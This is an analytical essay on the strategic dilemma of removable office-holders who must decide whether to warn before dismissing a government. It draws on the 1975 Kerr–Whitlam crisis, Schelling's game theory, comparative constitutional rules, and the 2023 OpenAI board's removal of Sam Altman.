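If involving the monarch does no harm, the governor-general should stop giving warnings once the chance of being recalled first passes about 29 per cent. Delay by the Palace helps by keeping that chance low. The last row shows why this may not have been enough for Kerr. Delay does not keep the monarch out of the dispute, and it may even increase the harm, since a monarch who delays is visibly holding up a prime minister's advice.

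How large c should be is a matter of opinion. Parish thinks Kerr's main motive was to protect the Queen from controversy. Crowned Republic's *Constitutional Guardian*, from an Australian monarchist campaign, holds that a viceroy should not even discuss using the reserve powers with the sovereign in advance. A governor-general who thinks this way will set c high and may stay silent even when a recall is unlikely to arrive in time.

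The chance that the government yields is just as important. Kerr was convinced that Whitlam would refuse. If q is only 0.05, a 4 per cent chance of losing the race is enough to make surprise the better choice, even if a warning puts no burden on the monarch. Kerr's silence therefore does not show that he thought a quick recall likely. An opinion piece in The Spectator Australia calls his failure to give an explicit warning the only substantive criticism of him, and argues that he could have avoided it had he not faced arbitrary removal. The model supports this if Kerr saw any chance of Whitlam giving way, because with no risk of recall and no burden on the Queen, a warning would have had no downside for him.

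The model also assumes that a dismissal is worth the same with or without notice. Voters might think better of a dismissal that followed a fair warning. If that raised its value from 6 to 8, a warning in the last row would be worth 6.64, more than a surprise. But voters might also think worse of a governor-general who seemed to be acting to escape a recall, which would favour surprise.

### How much notice to give

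A governor-general can also shorten the warning to a face-to-face ultimatum, which Kerr could have given Whitlam at Yarralumla. This makes r and c both zero, so the ultimatum beats a surprise for any q above zero. Even if this pressure cut the chance of yielding to 10 per cent, the ultimatum would be worth 6.4. Longer notice is better only if time to think or consult colleagues makes the prime minister much more likely to give way. Fear of recall is therefore a good reason to give short notice, but not a good reason to give none.

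A governor-general takes less risk in warning a prime minister against an action than in demanding one. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) distinguishes threats meant to stop someone from starting something from threats meant to make someone act. To deter an opponent, one can often simply wait, because the opponent has to make the first move. To compel an opponent, one usually has to start something and keep it going until the opponent complies. A governor-general who tells a prime minister "I would refuse that request" sets no deadline, and the prime minister can drop the idea quietly. Malcolm Turnbull received a warning much like this. "Call an election by Tuesday or I will dismiss you" gives the prime minister until Tuesday to seek the governor-general's recall. Kerr would have had to give this more dangerous kind of warning.

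Secrecy may be harder to keep now. Region (2025) reported that a dismissal like Whitlam's could happen again in theory but probably not in practice. It quoted a commentator who said politics and the media had changed since Kerr acted in "almost total secrecy". A leak would be worse for the governor-general than a warning, because it would give the prime minister time to seek a recall without first giving him or her a chance to back down.

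### The prime minister's matching choice

The prime minister has to decide whether to wait or to seek a recall first. Let p be the chance that the governor-general will dismiss the prime minister, and L the amount the prime minister would lose by it. Seeking a recall carries a political cost, k. There is also a chance, t, that the governor-general hears of the request and dismisses the prime minister before the monarch acts. Waiting has an expected loss of pL, and seeking a recall has an expected loss of k + tL. The recall is the better choice when:

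(p − t)L > k

If L is 10, k is 3 and t is 0.1, the prime minister should seek a recall once the chance of dismissal passes 40 per cent. Whitlam apparently thought the chance was close to zero, and he never asked for a recall. A clear warning would have raised his estimate sharply. Unless he meant to yield, he would then have had good reason to ring London and ask for a recall while he was still prime minister. A warning therefore gives the prime minister a chance to change course, as convention intends, but also the best reason to remove the person who gave it.

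Making governors-general more predictable creates the same problem. Davidson discusses a proposal by Bruce Hicks, a Canadian political scientist, that a governor-general should publicly commit to using the reserve powers in whatever way leaves elected members the most options. Hicks thinks this would reduce speculation and the sense of crisis, and he is probably right. But a prime minister who can predict when the governor-general will act can also work out the last safe moment to have the governor-general recalled. Under Hicks's rule the governor-general would also tend to wait, which would give the prime minister more time to arrange the recall.

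Once the governor-general suspects that the prime minister is considering a recall, waiting in silence also becomes risky, because the recall might come first. A surprise dismissal then has to come sooner. If the prime minister senses this, p rises and a recall becomes more attractive. Each can have a reason to move first even if both would have preferred that neither did.

### Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack

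Schelling (1958) analysed this predicament in a RAND Corporation paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. He imagines an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot, and so on, until one of them fires in self-defence. Two business partners face the same problem if each suspects the other of planning to run off with their joint assets. The partners are the closer comparison, since a governor-general and a prime minister normally work together and neither gains from a fight.

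The danger comes from the advantage of acting first. In Schelling's example from the Old West, a revolver let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, so each had reason to draw first. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing first. The United States and the Soviet Union could approach that position by protecting the missiles they kept for retaliation. Australia's prime minister and governor-general are closer to the gunfighters. Dismissal ends the prime minister's right to advise a recall, and recall ends the governor-general's power to dismiss, so whoever acts first removes the other's power to respond.

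Schelling asked whether rational people would talk themselves into an attack this way, and mostly concluded that they would not. In his basic example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. He then gives each side a known chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by mistake. If that chance is 20 per cent for both, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If one side's chance rises to 80 per cent, the other gets −0.14 by holding back and 0.1 by attacking, so it attacks. The unreliable side expects this and attacks as well. Attacking becomes the better choice when the other side's chance passes 50 per cent, and below that, thinking about what the other side fears adds nothing to the danger.

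On this account, a governor-general and a prime minister who were calm and knew each other's intentions would not drift into a race to act first. Schelling found that each side's fear could increase the other's under other conditions. One was nervousness, where each man's fright makes him more likely to shoot, which frightens the other. Another was an unreliable warning system. A commander who fears an attack will accept weaker evidence that one has begun, which makes a false alarm more likely and gives the enemy more to fear.

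Governors-general and prime ministers must judge each other's intentions from remarks at dinners, press reports and guesses about character, all of which are very poor evidence. Kerr took Whitlam's jokes as a threat. A calmer man might have dismissed them, perhaps wrongly. But in 1975 fear grew mainly on Kerr's side, because Whitlam was not frightened enough to respond in kind. Tuvalu in 2013 looks more like Schelling's staircase, where a householder and a burglar each fear that the other will shoot first, though the record does not show what either man in Tuvalu was thinking.

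Such spirals can also settle down. Suppose that whenever either side's estimate of the danger rises by ten percentage points, the other's rises by five. An initial ten-point scare then grows to only about thirteen points. If each side's estimate rose by as much as the other's, the growth would not stop. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces this part of Schelling's analysis to the models of national income that Schelling had built as a young economist, in which the system tends to settle after a shock. Wilson argues that Schelling brought the idea of stability from economics, and that it was not inherent in the logic of deterrence. This is a good reason not to assume that the dispute between the two offices would calm down by itself.

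Some evidence suggests that making pre-emption easier leads to more of it. *Reciprocal Fear and Castle Doctrine* (Sethi, 2012) applies Schelling's argument to American laws that widened the right to kill in self-defence. Sethi cites a study by Cheng and Hoekstra, who compared changes in crime between states that adopted such laws and states that did not. They found no deterrent effect on burglary, robbery or aggravated assault, and a 7 to 9 per cent increase in murder and manslaughter, or 500 to 700 extra deaths a year. Sethi suspects that many of these were pre-emptive killings in escalating disputes, though the figures alone do not establish this. Killings among strangers also differ greatly from constitutional disputes. Still, the study is a reason to be wary of trying to restore the balance by making it easier for both sides to strike.

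### Compliant holders and self-restraint

A prime minister who worries about dismissal can choose a governor-general who is unlikely to act, which draws less attention than recalling one. The power to remove makes this easier, because candidates who would resent working under the threat may decline the post, and those who accept know they can be removed. A government can also extend an appointment, which gives a governor-general who wants to stay a reason to be agreeable.

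There is little direct evidence of how often prime ministers choose this way, and the method is unreliable. Whitlam had recommended Kerr, who later dismissed him. Governors-general often outlast the prime minister who chose them and then serve under someone who had no say in their selection, as Isaacs did for four years after Scullin lost office. A prime minister may also want a respected figure for the credit the appointment brings, and such a figure is harder to remove quietly.

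Fear of recall could also produce Evatt's over-careful governor-general, even if the rules were clear. Suppose that the governor-general in the model can also do nothing, and values this at 5.5, compared with 6 for a surprise dismissal. A governor-general who refuses on principle to ambush a prime minister, as Samantha Mostyn has suggested she would, has to choose between a warning and doing nothing. The warning is worth 5.1 when the recall is likely to come first, and 5.38 when the recall is unlikely but involving the monarch carries a significant penalty, so this governor-general does nothing in both cases. A rule against ambushes, without protection from recall, can therefore leave the government unchecked in cases where Kerr would have acted.

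Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether fear of recall had influenced a governor-general's decision. In 2008 the governor-general of Canada agreed to suspend parliament two sitting days before the opposition was likely to defeat the government. Davidson cites a later analysis of the views of 25 constitutional scholars, most of whom thought that she could have refused. Nothing in his account suggests that she feared for her post, and she may have judged that suspension was right. But a governor-general who feared recall could have made the same decision.

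### Costly recalls, like-minded successors and unused powers

The political damage a recall would cause protects governors-general most of the time, because the prime minister would have to explain to voters why the person who might have stopped the government had to go. With a 30 per cent chance of dismissal, the prime minister in the example above would rather wait than accept that damage. The protection is weaker in an acute crisis. A prime minister who is almost certain to be dismissed will be deterred from a recall only if the political damage would be nearly as bad as losing office. Prime ministers in that position are also the ones a governor-general most needs to restrain.

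A recall also achieves little if the successor dismisses the government. The successor would face the same facts that alarmed the governor-general, and a state governor who stepped in as administrator would not owe the governorship to the prime minister. If, in the model, the recall has an even chance of taking effect before the dismissal and the successor has an even chance of dismissing the government, the value of being recalled first rises from 0 to 3. The value of a warning rises from 5.1 to 6.15, just enough to make warning the better choice. However, the prime minister has some control over who takes over and when, and the replacement would know exactly how the vacancy arose.

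The most important reply is that a power may deter without being used, even when people doubt that it would be. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), a mathematical study of how alliances decide to respond to an attack, uses a deliberately simple rule. An attacker holds back once the chance of a response reaches the gain from attacking divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from the response. If a prime minister would gain 2 by defying the constitution and lose 8 if dismissed for it, a 20 per cent chance of dismissal is enough, so even a governor-general who would probably do nothing can deter them.

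Unlike an attacker facing an alliance, a prime minister can have the defender removed by writing to the monarch, and this changes the result when the stakes are high. Suppose, as before, that a recall subtracts 3 from the prime minister's payoff and that the governor-general has a 10 per cent chance of striking first. A prime minister who would gain 2 by defiance and lose 8 if dismissed does better to back down, because a recall is worth −2. If the prime minister would instead gain 6 and lose 4, backing down is better than defiance only once the chance of dismissal passes 60 per cent. But a recall is worth 2, so it becomes the best choice once that chance passes 40 per cent. The threat of dismissal therefore deters the smaller abuse, but in the larger case a threat strong enough to deter would already have led to a recall.

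Schelling's work also gives a reason to doubt how far vague powers deter. He thought that keeping an opponent guessing works when events might get out of everyone's control. It works much less well when the threat depends only on someone choosing to carry it out, because the opponent may guess that they would prefer not to when the time comes. In 1975 the money was running out whatever anyone decided, which put pressure on both sides of parliament. But the threat of dismissal depended on Kerr's choice alone, and Whitlam thought he knew what Kerr would choose.

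## Rules that protect the holder from dismissal, and what they cost

A governor-general has reason to keep quiet if a recall might take effect before they can act, or if a dispute over it would involve the monarch. Reformers have tried to remove those reasons by changing who decides on a recall, on what grounds, how quickly, and who takes over afterwards.

### Removal by parliament

Solomon Islands takes the decision to dismiss a governor-general away from the prime minister. Section 27 of its constitution, in the official reprint on PacLII, a database of Pacific law, gives the governor-general a five-year term. The monarch can end it early only if two-thirds of all members of parliament vote to request it "for misbehaviour or for such other cause as may be prescribed by Parliament". A government with an ordinary majority could presumably pass an act adding new grounds, but it would still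 need the votes of two-thirds of the members to use them.

In the Solomon Islands crisis of 1994, the governor-general, Moses Pitakaka, openly challenged the prime minister, Francis Billy Hilly, for weeks before dismissing him. The judgment of the Court of Appeal of Solomon Islands (1994) sets out the sequence. On 31 August Pitakaka asked why parliament had not met. Hilly answered that his party was unsure of defeating a no-confidence motion, and that he could either put off parliament indefinitely or resign. On 5 October Hilly admitted in writing that he no longer had a majority, and Pitakaka advised him to resolve the situation. When Hilly still did nothing, Pitakaka issued a warrant removing him and ordered the Speaker to summon parliament for 31 October.

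Hilly could not have responded by having Pitakaka recalled, because that took 32 votes in the 47-member parliament. Hilly had won office with 24, and six members had since left his party. Pitakaka may have had other reasons to be open, since Hilly himself conceded the facts. But each warning gave Hilly a chance to give way without putting Pitakaka's post at risk. In the model's terms, the chance of being recalled first was close to zero and the monarch had nothing to decide, so a warning was worth giving even if it was unlikely to work.

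The same constitution restricts the governor-general. Under section 34 the governor-general must remove a prime minister whom parliament has voted out, and the section covers no other kind of dismissal. The court declined to decide whether Pitakaka's warrant was valid. It held that a prime minister who admits to having no majority cannot insist that the governor-general act only on his advice, and it left the rest to parliament. Solomon Mamaloni, the opposition leader, became prime minister that November. Summoning parliament was enough to settle the dispute, as it was in Tuvalu in 2013.

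The rule for vacancies is weaker. Section 28 passes the governor-general's functions to the Speaker, and to the chief justice only if no Speaker is available. In 1994 the Speaker joined Hilly in suing Pitakaka, so if Hilly had found the votes to remove Pitakaka, the reserve powers would have passed to Hilly's co-plaintiff.

Papua New Guinea's parliament elects the governor-general. In December 2011, parliament and the Supreme Court disagreed about who was prime minister. On 12 December, the court ruled that Peter O'Neill's appointment in August had been invalid and restored Sir Michael Somare. Parliament elected O'Neill again the same day. The governor-general, Sir Michael Ogio, sided with the court. *GG declares Somare PM* (Raitano, 2011) reported that he considered himself "duty-bound" to give effect to the court's decisions.

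Ogio swore in Somare's ministers on the morning of 14 December, and parliament suspended him at about three that afternoon. According to Nicholas (2011), in *GG ousted*, the Speaker, Jeffrey Nape, automatically became acting governor-general, presided over O'Neill's swearing-in, and signed papers dismissing the ministers Ogio had sworn in that morning. CSIS's *Constitutional Crisis Erupts in Papua New Guinea* noted that the country had two prime ministers, two cabinets and two governors-general for a time.

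Five days later, Ogio wrote to Nape that the advice behind his earlier decision had been flawed and that he now recognised O'Neill's group as the legitimate government. *GG recognises O'Neill as PM* (Nicholas, 2011) reports that Parliament immediately lifted the suspension. Ogio may have received better legal advice. RNZ's *Suspension of PNG Governor-General lifted, O'Neill recognised as PM* (2011) reports that the head of the public service and the police chief had also switched their support to O'Neill by then. But a suspension that ends as soon as the holder agrees with the people who imposed it clearly pressures him to agree.

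In May 2012 the Supreme Court of Papua New Guinea held in *In re Constitution Section 19(1)* (2012) that both O'Neill's second election and Nape's confirmation of it were invalid, so Ogio's first decision had been lawful. The ruling came too late to help Ogio, and the court accepted that the acts O'Neill's government had carried out in good faith would stand.

Requiring a parliamentary vote for dismissal therefore protects a governor-general from a prime minister who has lost parliament's support, but not from a majority, which may itself be breaking the law. A two-thirds requirement makes such a dismissal less likely, though a government with a landslide majority could still reach that threshold.

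### Fixed terms and stated grounds

Scullin's letter promised Isaacs five years, but it had no legal force. A term fixed in law protects the holder only if the law also limits early removal. Where it does, a prime minister who expects trouble has to wait for the term to run out. Waiting can still help a government that is able to delay a confrontation for a few months and then choose a more agreeable successor.

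Renewable terms also put pressure on the holder, though less openly than the threat of dismissal. In Solomon Islands a governor-general may serve twice, so one who wants a second term needs parliament's support again and has a reason not to offend the majority. A single longer term would remove that reason, but it would also keep a poor choice in office for longer.

Stated grounds for removal, such as misbehaviour or incapacity, require whoever wants to remove the holder to make a case. How well they protect the holder depends on who judges the case and whether the holder stays in office meanwhile. A prime minister whom the holder has warned of dismissal would be tempted to call the warning itself misbehaviour. In Solomon Islands, members of parliament decide whether a governor-general has misbehaved, so the two-thirds requirement probably protects the governor-general more than the need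 to show misbehaviour does.

### Two proposals for an Australian republic

In 1999 Australians voted on replacing the monarch and the governor-general with a president. Under the bill, summarised in Parliament of Australia's *Constitution Alteration (Establishment of Republic) 1999* (1999), a two-thirds majority of the federal parliament would have chosen the president. However, the prime minister could have removed the president simply by signing a document, with immediate effect. The prime minister would then have had 30 days to seek the approval of the House of Representatives, but a refusal would not have reinstated the president.

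This would have made the race between the two offices faster. In the earlier example, the prime minister gained by seeking a recall once the chance of dismissal passed 40 per cent. That threshold falls to 30 per cent if there is no wait for the monarch, because the governor-general cannot use the wait to act first. Even the face-to-face ultimatum that Kerr could safely have given Whitlam would have become risky, since a prime minister could arrive with the removal already signed.

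The bill had two mitigating features. It would have removed the monarch, and the risk of embarrassing the monarch was Kerr's strongest reason for silence. The longest-serving state governor available would have taken over, so the prime minister could not have picked the replacement in the middle of a crisis. Neither feature would have helped a president who gave a warning and was dismissed that afternoon.

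Sir Gerard Brennan, a former chief justice of Australia, nevertheless thought the arrangement workable. In *Pathway to a Republic (part 2)*, Brennan (2011) recalled that he, Sir Anthony Mason and the former governor-general Sir Zelman Cowen had said publicly that it would preserve responsible government, even if it was not ideal. They were concerned about a president defying ministers, and instant removal addresses that well.

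About 55 per cent of voters rejected the bill, but this is not clear evidence about the removal clause, because many republicans wanted to elect the president themselves. *An Elected President for an Australian Republic* (2001) objected to both the method of appointment and the removal clause, describing the proposed office as "an appointed head of state dismissible at any time by the prime minister".

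The Australian Republic Movement, the main campaign for a republic, reversed its position in 2022. Under its Australian Choice Model, each state and territory parliament would nominate one candidate for head of state and the federal parliament up to three, according to the Australian Monarchist League's *Text of 2022 Republic Model*. Voters would choose among them. A simple majority in both houses could remove the head of state for misbehaviour or incapacity. Monash Lens' *Australia's future* (2022) counts this removal rule among the proposal's most significant improvements.

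Under the two-house requirement, neither Whitlam nor Fraser could have removed Kerr alone in 1975, because Whitlam controlled the House of Representatives and Fraser controlled the Senate. Australian governments rarely control both houses, but John Howard's did from 2005. Such a government could remove a head of state with only its own members' votes if they were willing to call the head of state's conduct misbehaviour.

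The model also narrows the power it protects. Monash Lens' *Whitlam dismissal 50 years on* explains that the head of state could no longer dismiss a prime minister who holds the confidence of the lower house. Kerr could not have dismissed Whitlam, so he would have had no such plan to keep secret. But the Senate could still refuse supply, and no one could then remove the government or force an election. Monash Lens suggests that the government might carry on for a limited time with less money, as American governments have done. The Australian Republic Movement calls the model a starting point and planned public forums from 2024 to test it.

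| Arrangement | Who decides on removal | Grounds | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia now | Prime minister, by advice to the monarch | None required | When the monarch acts |
| Solomon Islands | Two-thirds of all members of parliament | Misbehaviour, or another cause set by parliament | When the monarch acts on the vote |
| Australian bill of 1999 | Prime minister alone | None required | Immediately |
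| Australian Choice Model, 2022 | Simple majority in both houses | Misbehaviour or incapacity | After both votes |

### A delay agreed in advance

Ken Parish's post on Club Troppo proposes a remedy that would not change the text of the Constitution. At a quiet time, the leaders of all the main parties would jointly ask the monarch to follow a set procedure whenever a prime minister sought to recall a governor-general who had warned of dismissal. The monarch would first obtain written opinions from at least two recently retired chief justices of Australia on whether the legal conditions for dismissal existed, whether dismissal would respect convention, and whether the warning had been suitable in nature and timing. Depending on their answers, the monarch could delay the recall until the warning expired.

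The prime minister would still decide, and would still need no grounds. Only the timing would change, and only if the governor-general had given a warning. That condition is the proposal's best feature, because a governor-general who said nothing would gain no protection, whereas the other designs protect open and secretive holders alike.

Delay alone may not be enough. Suppose it removes every risk of a recall arriving first, but involving the monarch does as much harm as in the last row of the earlier example. A warning is then worth 5.8, still less than the 6 for a surprise dismissal. If the parties' agreement also halved the harm to the monarch, the warning would be worth 6.5. Parish expects the agreement to do this, because the monarch would be following a procedure that both sides had requested.

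The proposal has some gaps:

- It does nothing before a warning. A prime minister who sensed trouble could seek a recall early and face no delay.
- Two chief justices may disagree. In 1975 the serving chief justice, Barwick, thought that losing supply justified dismissal. The constitutional scholar George Winterton thought that only losing the confidence of the lower house did.
- A later prime minister might refuse to be bound. Parish himself points out, in an exchange below the post, that the federal parliament cannot tie its successors' hands. An agreement between party leaders would be weaker still, and a monarch who relied on it against the advice of a serving prime minister would be in the dispute that the agreement was meant to prevent.

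A commenter on the post objected that a constitution should be changed only by formal amendment. Parish replied that Australians had never voted for the present arrangement either, since it grew out of changes in the relationship with Britain. He is right about the history, but the objection still has some force, because a delay based only on an understanding is hardest to rely on when someone wants to break it.

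Parish also outlines a republican version, in which the retired chief justices would themselves decide whether to remove the president after the prime minister advised it. That would settle who makes the final decision, but it would give two unelected lawyers a power that no one in Australia has now.

### Written codes

Codes for the reserve powers usually aim to make decisions predictable. They affect recall only where they make it safer for the holder to warn the government. Davidson proposes a code of practice, approved by the federal parliament and perhaps by two-thirds of its members, that would guide the governor-general but would not be enforceable in court. He does not discuss recall, but his code could easily cover it, for example by providing that the governor-general should warn a prime minister before dismissing them, and that the prime minister should not seek a recall until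 the warning period has ended.

A prime minister could ignore such a clause, but the public would see him break a rule that his own party had voted for. In the model, this makes a recall more politically damaging to him. The clause also makes a warning less of a personal threat, because a governor-general who gives one is following a procedure. The added political damage would probably not deter a prime minister who is almost certain to be dismissed.

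Stronger versions have made little progress. In the 1980s, an advisory committee to Australia's Constitutional Commission backed an unenforceable code. The commission preferred to amend the Constitution so that a governor-general could dismiss a prime minister only after the House had declared its lack of confidence. Neither proposal was put to voters in the 1988 referendum. Australians have approved only 8 of 45 proposed constitutional amendments, which is one reason Davidson prefers a code.

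Making the rules legally enforceable also has a drawback. Brennan quotes Sir Harry Gibbs, another former chief justice, who argued that a president may ignore the conventions if courts cannot enforce them, but that if courts can, the delay and uncertainty could be very damaging in a crisis.

### Protected offices outside monarchy

Because there are so few cases involving the Crown, other officials are a useful comparison if the people they watched had promised, or were legally required, not to remove them freely.

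In May 1973 the US attorney general, Elliot Richardson, appointed Archibald Cox as special prosecutor to investigate the Watergate burglary and the White House's part in covering it up. A Justice Department regulation barred Cox's removal except for "extraordinary improprieties". Cox demanded tapes of President Nixon's conversations. On 20 October he explained at a press conference why he would not accept a compromise, and Nixon ordered his dismissal that evening. Richardson refused and resigned, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox.

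A federal judge ruled in November that the dismissal was illegal, but Cox did not ask for his job back. The regulation had delayed Nixon by only a few hours, because he could ask one official after another until somebody signed the dismissal. Parish's delay would depend on the monarch, whom a prime minister cannot replace, so it would be stronger than the promise to Cox, though less formal.

Dismissing Cox still did Nixon little good. Public anger forced him to hand over tapes and accept a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, whose removal required the agreement of congressional leaders. Jaworski won the remaining tapes in the Supreme Court in July 1974, and Nixon resigned in August. The political damage and a determined successor protected the investigation after the regulation had failed to. Both came about because Cox had fought in public, so people knew why he was dismissed. Cox had no power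 to remove Nixon, so he could not have acted first.

US inspectors general, who audit and investigate federal departments from within, had firmer protection on paper. A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with detailed reasons, before removing one. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email, without notice. Eight sued, and in September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that he had plainly broken the law. She declined to reinstate them, partly because he could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

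The 30-day notice period was meant to let Congress object while the inspector general was still at work. If a dismissal takes effect without the required notice, Congress loses that chance, and a court ruling eight months later cannot restore it. A required delay therefore works only if the removal cannot take effect until the delay ends.

Limits on the grounds for removal have also become less secure in the United States. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep two members of independent boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals, although the law allowed removal only for cause. The Court thought the government risked more harm if a removed official kept using executive power than the official risked from being kept out. In December 2025 the administration asked the Court to overrule the 1935 decision that supports much of this protection.

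European data protection officers have less power but better protection. Organisations that handle a lot of personal data must appoint one to advise them and monitor whether they obey privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids an employer to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing this job, and the national regulator can fine a company that does so. The officer also reports to the highest level of management and deals with the regulator.

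An employer can still claim some other reason for a dismissal. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, saying it was moving the work to an outside provider. German law went further than the European rule by requiring a serious cause for any dismissal, so the officer did not have to prove the employer's real motive. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that a country may add such protection, as long as employers can still remove an officer who lacks the necessary qualities or does not do the work.

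A data protection officer can warn an employer without much fear, because warning is the job and the law forbids retaliation for it. But the officer cannot stop the company from using the data. Protecting such an officer from dismissal carries little risk, since a bad one can waste the employer's time but can't take over its decisions. Protecting a governor-general is more worrying, because a governor-general can dismiss a government.

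### The objection that the holder answers to nobody

The model in the previous section covers when a governor-general would prefer to warn, but not whether the governor-general is right that the government should change course or leave office. A governor-general whom nobody can remove may be wrong and feel no pressure to reconsider.

Brennan argues that, under the existing system, the risk of abrupt removal on the prime minister's advice deters a governor-general from using a reserve power without justification. A president with a fixed term would not face that risk, and he doubts that convention alone would restrain such a president. Gibbs had the same doubt about a president who no longer represented a monarch.

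American experience suggests that protecting a prosecutor from dismissal has a cost. After President Nixon had the Watergate special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, dismissed in 1973, Congress passed a law in 1978 under which judges appointed special prosecutors whom the attorney general could remove only for good cause. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1988. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting alone, warned that a prosecutor and staff assigned only to investigate one person would have no other duties to limit how far they went. In the 1990s Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton moved from an old property deal to an affair with an intern. By 1999, when Congress let the law lapse, many members of both parties had come to agree with Scalia.

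However, recall is a poor deterrent against the worst kind of overreach, an unjustified dismissal planned in secret. The prime minister would not know to advise a recall beforehand and would have no right to advise one afterwards. The threat mainly deters governors-general who explain their intentions first. Brennan notes that Kerr faced the prospect of removal on 11 November 1975, and Kerr went ahead with the dismissal.

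Recall does restrain open political meddling. Hannah lost his dormant commission after attacking the Whitlam government in a speech, which was a fair penalty for breaking a rule that protects everyone. A requirement that removal be for cause, as judged by parliament, could also deal with such cases, though more slowly. The delay would do little harm when neither the holder nor the government is about to dismiss the other.

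Brennan himself proposes checking the decision rather than the office-holder. Before using a reserve power, a president would have to satisfy a Constitutional Council of three former governors-general, presidents or senior judges. The council would ask whether the president had reasonable grounds to believe that the step was absolutely necessary to uphold the law or responsible government. If the council agreed, no court could reopen the matter, but the courts could intervene if it refused and the president acted anyway.

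Requiring the holder to consult an impartial council deals with the objection that one person acting alone may misjudge, and the council could probably meet within a day. The requirement would suit a president protected from dismissal much better than a governor-general who serves at pleasure. Kerr would have had to tell three more people his plans while Whitlam could still have him recalled, and any of them might have let it slip.

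Defenders of a protected governor-general also argue that voters can reverse a dismissal. Canadian voters returned Mackenzie King within three months of Byng refusing him an election. But voters can act only after the fact, and in 1975 Australians voted with Fraser already in office as prime minister and Whitlam campaigning to return. A prime minister given a week's notice can ask parliament, the courts or the public to correct a mistake before losing office, so protection does the least harm when it applies only to a governor-general who gives notice.

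## Boards, trustees and evaluators that AI companies can replace

Kerr kept his plans from Whitlam because Whitlam could seek his recall. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave their chief executive, Sam Altman, no warning either, although he had no formal power to remove them. They dismissed him on a Friday and agreed the following Tuesday to take him back, and most of them then lost their seats. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have since set up or altered several bodies to check their leaders. The members of these bodies have little protection against being replaced.

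### The OpenAI board's power over Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, would benefit everyone. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, and the nonprofit's board kept control. Investors had no vote, so they had little recourse against the directors (Fortune, 2023).

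By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three were co-founders: Sam Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article published just after the crisis, a majority of directors could add or remove members, and the board was "answerable only to itself". A simple majority could also dismiss the chief executive.

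Altman therefore had one vote in six and needed three allies to remove a fellow director. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reports Toner's claim that he tried to push her off the board by "lying to other board members". Altman has conceded less, saying in March 2024 that he could have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

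### Why the directors gave no notice

According to Toner, the directors struggled for years to get reliable information. She said they learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman did not tell them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2024), she said he always had a convenient excuse when they raised concerns, so for a long time they did nothing. Gizmodo reported that two executives told the board in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman and provided screenshots as evidence.

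OpenAI's directors decided to act without telling Sam Altman. In The Verge's *Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired*, Toner says it was clear to them that "as soon as Sam had any inkling" of their plans, he would do everything he could to stop them from reaching a vote.

Kerr had reasoned in much the same way, though Altman could only have tried to win over the directors one at a time. That might have been enough, because four of the six voted to dismiss him, and the vote would have been tied if any one of those four had sided with him. Sutskever, one of the four, did change sides within days. In the model of warning and surprise, the chance that the other side acts first can therefore be high even when it has no legal power of removal.

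Fear of Altman does not fully explain the directors' secrecy. Once the four directors had committed themselves in writing, they could have asked him to resign quietly without risking the vote. Consulting investors or senior staff beforehand would have been much riskier, since any of them might have told him. But because the directors consulted so few people, hardly anyone was ready to defend his removal when it became public.

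### Four days in November

中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article, retells Altman's dismissal based on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on more than 300 interviews. On 17 November, Altman was in Las Vegas for a Grand Prix when he joined a video call. Sutskever told him that the board had dismissed him and was about to announce it. Altman asked how he could help.

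The announcement said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no details. Although Brockman was the chairman, he had not known about the meeting beforehand. The directors also removed him from the board, and he left the company at once, according to Fortune (2023).

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and quickly tried to rehire Altman and Brockman. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to both men and to colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of the roughly 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned and reinstated the two. According to Hao, Murati signed first, although she had earlier complained to the board about Altman's management. Sutskever also signed.

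The employees were in a position somewhat like the Australian Senate's in 1975. They could not remove the directors, but they could withhold the labour the organisation needed to keep running. In Australia, the Senate was already withholding funding when Kerr dismissed Whitlam, and the dismissal ended the shortage. At OpenAI, the dismissal caused the shortage, and the directors could find nobody except Altman who could end it. Kerr had Whitlam's replacement waiting in a side room, but the first person the OpenAI board appointed to replace Altman wanted him back.

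Toner later told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to try to make her restore Altman (Fortune, 2023). She also said that people who had had terrible experiences with Altman found it very hard to speak up that week, because he might return and make their lives miserable (Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*). If she is right, the board had to defend its decision without its best evidence because Altman could dismiss its witnesses, though not the directors themselves.

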